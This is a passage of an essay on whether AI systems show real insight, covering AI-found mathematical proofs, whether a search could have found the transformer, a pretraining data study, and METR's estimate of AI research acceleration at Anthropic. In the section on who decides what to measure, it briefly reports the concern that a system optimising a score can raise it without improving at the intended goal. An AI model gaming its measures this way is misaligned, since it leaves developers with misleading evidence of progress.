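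Computer scientists had built many other results on the hypothesis, so refuting it comes close to doubting textbooks, as Wolf asked for. But people had already posed the problem, since stating the hypothesis also means stating what would refute it. Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This suggests that people had the technical skill but lacked the idea, which AI supplied.

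The clearest testimony that AI can invent comes from three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song. On 23 November they posted a fast method for finding a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all its points with the lowest total weight. The method uses no randomness and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, a combination that researchers had sought for decades. As Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. Authors have good reason to claim more credit than this, so the statement is quite believable.

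### Recombination in the October results

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes several of them in detail. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers all lie on a single line. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that none of these zeros lies beyond a certain distance from the line. OpenAI's paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is plainly recombination. Yet the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge proved the hypothesis itself on 20 November using internal Claude models.

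A second result settles whether any single method can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no such method exists for whole numbers, but they could not settle the case of fractions because they lacked a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers among them. The model's proof does not need that formula. It tackles the problem in a new way that avoids an obstacle that had stopped everyone else, so it counts as insight in the sense that matters here.

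In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer already knew the trick, but the model found these two places to use it, which is close to the kind of connection Patel asked about in 2023. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in these papers could do all sorts of new things with them.

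### How many problems, and of what kind

A sceptic might reply that the models succeed mainly at finding counterexamples, where a machine can try one object after another until one breaks the rule. Gowers (2026) gave this some support in August, observing in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all the most famous problems language models had solved were settled by counterexamples, although the models could also find difficult proofs.

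He also showed that it is surprisingly hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov's theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Denying this means claiming that, however far one counts, there are always larger odd numbers that are not. Vinogradov proved that past some point every odd number is such a sum, so in a formal sense he found a counterexample to the denial. Nobody would describe his work that way, because the difficulty lay in proving something about every large odd number.

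Later counts do not support the sceptic. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In early December, it counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples also made up about a fifth of OpenAI's October release (78 of 372), though the two counts probably overlap.

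Successes are easier to interpret when the number of attempts is known. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom pass on several cautions from the mathematician Terence Tao: companies announce successes and not failures, human guidance may have steered the search, and an answer may draw heavily on existing papers. Their own test avoids the first two problems. They chose 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems $300 per question and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two questions (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

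OpenAI's October release also addresses part of Tao's criticism. The company posed about 4,000 problems and reported results on roughly 9% of them. It counts 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that nearly all the results came from one agent and one prompt, which leaves little room for human steering. The models fail on most open problems, but so do mathematicians, and a company can keep trying new problems after thousands of failures.

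### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, suggests training a model only on what people knew before 1905, giving it the puzzling experimental data of the time, and seeing whether it invents special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. Mentat's *The Einstein test* quotes him as saying that current systems "clearly can't" do this.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar. He spent about a month training a small model on roughly 22 billion words of text from before 1900 and on physics of the period, then gave it experimental results. At one point it generated the conclusion that light "must be composed of disconnected parts", which is close to an idea from quantum theory. It also generated explanations of particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. Hla judged the near misses to be "sophisticated plausibility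 matching" rather than physical intuition.

This is weak evidence about larger models, because his was small. The test is also hard to design well, because whoever picks the puzzling data already knows which puzzles turned out to matter, and their choice gives the model a hint. Much of the mathematics of special relativity also existed before 1905. Zahavy notes that Henri Poincaré had treated the theory's altered time as "fictitious", while Einstein said it was simply time. Examiners would have to decide whether a model had taken Einstein's step or had only written a sentence that resembled it.

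In one respect the mathematics of 2026 is already a test of this kind, since the problems were still open and no training text contained a full solution. But people had supplied the questions, which a stricter test would leave out. For example, we could test whether a model that knew only what Euclid knew would arrive at the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry, which Ord thinks someone could have explained to Euclid in an afternoon. But far too little text survives from that time to train such a model.

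## Whether AI research needs new ideas, or mainly engineering and experiments

Given AI's results in mathematics, critics are left with a narrower claim, that AI can answer the questions people pose but has not shown that it can choose good ones. Patel, whose question about missing discoveries started the argument, now thinks this matters little for AI research. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In his essay of 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks these systems would then make so much progress in one year that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

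Patel argues that mathematics and AI research have different aims. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing a field such as topology matters far more to them than solving any one puzzle. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and it will keep a trick that works even if nobody can explain it. Patel adds that the past decade and a half of progress in AI has needed little new theory. He therefore expects that working through random conjectures would be of limited value to mathematics, but that the equivalent in AI research, trying thousands of small changes and keeping the ones that help, would be enormously valuable. He thinks this work suits current models, which are very persistent and good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

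To Ord's doubts about questions and new fields, Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to supply either.

The weak point in Patel's argument is that a field can need insight even if it doesn't need theory. Amodei's belief that bigger models would work almost everywhere involved no new theory, but it changed what the whole industry worked on. Patel's argument also works only if such ideas turn up through persistent testing and recombination. His main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

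### Could a search have found the transformer?

Before the transformer, most language networks were recurrent. They read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. This was slow, and the networks tended to lose track of distant words. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and his colleagues added attention, which lets a network look at all the words in a sentence and give more weight to the relevant ones. *A History of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that attention already existed when researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. They built a network that relied on attention and dropped word-by-word reading, so chips could process all the words of a training text at once.

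Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. *you could have invented transformers*, a piece on Gwern's website, tries to reconstruct how. It begins with ordinary network layers and adds known fixes that let deep networks train properly. It then makes the weights that mix neighbouring words depend on the words themselves. In the final step, the network computes a separate set of weights for each word, covering every other word in the sequence. The piece calls this the "single trickiest step" and says it isn't obvious how to get there.

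According to *Neuron Makers*, an online account of the period, transformer co-inventor Jakob Uszkoreit was convinced that networks did not need to process text in order, and he kept telling colleagues who did not want to hear it. If that is right, the parts were available, but most people were unwilling to discard something everyone used. Discarding it counts as insight because it changed how researchers tackled the problem.

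A search over network designs might still have found the transformer. Suppose a network has ten design choices with three options each, for 59,049 possible networks. A company could train many of them at a small size and compare how well they translate, which was the transformer's original purpose. The list of options would only need to include "no recurrence". We don't know whether a model in 2015 would have included it, and the list is much easier to write in hindsight.

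Small tests can also mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. A search using small networks could rank such a change too low, and someone would then have to guess that it was worth an expensive test at larger scale.

### The pretraining study

Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress may come from better data. Patel tested this with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a language model and one public collection of text. They trained small models from scratch using different combinations of recipe and text, including all 49 pairings at one level of computing power. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly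 multiple-choice questions.

Replacing the 2019 training text with the 2025 text let a model reach the same score with a twelfth of the computing power, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on the whole internet and used much better filters, such as a program trained to predict which text will improve a model. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could make many such improvements by training on different data and checking the result.

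The two factors multiply to about 44, but when Patel and Han changed both the text and the recipe, the saving was only about 15-fold (a factor of 1.57 a year for six years). So the gains probably overlap, or the measurements are noisy. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have room to absorb some low-quality text. They think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot show. The study leaves out reinforcement learning, the source of many of the gains of the past two years.

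It therefore supports Patel's view of one part of AI research, though at a much smaller scale than the leading laboratories work at. The filters were also ideas, but modest ones that a quick experiment could confirm.

### Who decides what to measure?

All this testing needs a score, and Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had ignored how hard it is to define one. A system that optimises a score may raise it without getting better at what people wanted. Wu thinks turning vague goals into measures that resist this is "most of the game" in building AGI, and that Patel skips the problem by assuming AI will automate the data as well.

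Patel replied on 24 November that good measures already exist. One is prediction error on unseen text, which pretraining is meant to reduce. Others would apply to any kind of AI, such as how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also argued that real advances improve results on many measures at once. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the method then worked in many other areas.

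This is a good answer to the claim that general progress can't be measured, since a trick that raises the score on one test is unlikely to raise it on all of them, but it is a weaker answer to Wu, who said that finding the measures is the hard part. Patel ran into that difficulty in his own study with Han. They could not compare their models by prediction error because the training texts differed, so they used benchmarks instead, and they acknowledged that different methods would probably have done better on other benchmarks. Unfamiliar video games are a useful measure partly because people spent years designing the ARC tests, and even on those tests, changing the harness changed the scores a great deal.

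But people don't need to invent a measure for every experiment, because machines can use a good one thousands of times. Inventing measures, the job Wu identified, still seems to need people. How much of this work there is depends on how often AI research involves goals that nobody knows how to score.

### Measurements at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data for about 11 weeks from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance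 accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, without a lasting change of pace. The case for a faster pace depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

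The estimate is for "well-specified tasks", which are problems that someone has already posed and that a program or another model can grade, so it may not apply to vaguer work that depends more on insight. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also quotes METR as writing that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might happen soon. For now, progress seems to have doubled while people still supplied or approved the most important ideas. That supports Patel's claim that much of the research is engineering and experiments, but it doesn't show that AI can do the rest.

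The speed-up in researchers' own work may be much larger than the speed-up in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out roughly as follows:

1. A model's abilities depend on both computing power and software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Software improvements need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
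3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But her figure assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and she calls it very uncertain.

If a tenfold speed-up is about right, then by the speed-up formula from the start of the argument, no more than a tenth of the work can be insight that stays at human speed. So either insight takes up little of researchers' time, or AI speeds it up too, or cheap experiments have begun to replace it.

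Replacing insight with experiments saves time only if the experiments can be run very quickly. The 100-day project described earlier had 20 days of insight and 80 days of other work. Suppose, for illustration, that the team can skip 10 days of thinking by running extra trials that would once have taken 100 days. The project then needs 10 days of thinking and what would once have been 180 days of other work.

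| Other work | Original plan | Extra trials replace half the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 20 + 80/10 = 28 days | 10 + 180/10 = 28 days |
| 100 times faster | 20 + 80/100 = 20.8 days | 10 + 180/100 = 11.8 days |

The team gains nothing from the swap at ten times the speed, but at a hundred times, the swap raises the overall speed-up from 4.8 to 8.5, above the old ceiling of 5.

But experiments need chips, and writing code faster does not produce more chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) accept that a fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel. They expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as they have in the past, so they think the limit would slow progress but not necessarily keep it from accelerating.

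Anthropic reported in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This estimate is hard to interpret because it relies on ratings by Claude models, and because a quarter of the work may contain much less than a quarter of the important ideas. Still, such a steep rise in six months would be surprising if the models could only carry out instructions.

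### Where the remaining sceptics expect friction

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that models will become central to building their successors but doubts that each round of improvement will make the next one bigger. He thinks the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's prediction error by running one experiment after another, but people do not always find a model with lower error more useful.

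Lambert thinks the best researchers are instead good at getting many ideas to work together. His example is post-training, the stage in which a company turns a model that has learned from text into a useful product. He attributes over 90% of the difficulty to gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder the next advance becomes. For these reasons he expected progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

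Lambert wrote this in March, and METR's estimate is some evidence against it, since progress that doubles its pace isn't steady. But the estimate covers the kind of task he already expected agents to master. The same acceleration in work that requires balancing many goals would be stronger evidence against his view.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said researchers get held up wherever a model has poor judgement or cannot check its own work. A model can therefore write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times more productive. He said each new model amazes people and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so", and he thought this cycle might repeat more often than they expect. Another guest, Charlie O'Neill of the company Baseten, thought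 the outcome depended on how far current training methods are from the best possible way for a machine to learn. If they are very far from it, the most valuable idea may be one that replaces them, and it is hard to see which existing score could be used to find it.

People with these doubts are no longer confident that nothing dramatic will happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of the same outcome before 2029 above 50%.

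The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that a company could automate the tasks in research without automating the process. It could have an agent for every step and still need people to notice that a promising line of work has stopped producing results, or that two projects should be combined.

Narayanan also worries that researchers who all rely on the same models may have more similar ideas. That would be a problem for the plan to replace thinking with trials, because a thousand trials are much less useful if they are variations on the same few guesses. Goedecke ran into this with his idea generator, and Lambert expects more repetition as companies put more agents on a problem. A laboratory can ask its agents for variety, but it would need a way to tell whether the new ideas differ in ways that matter.
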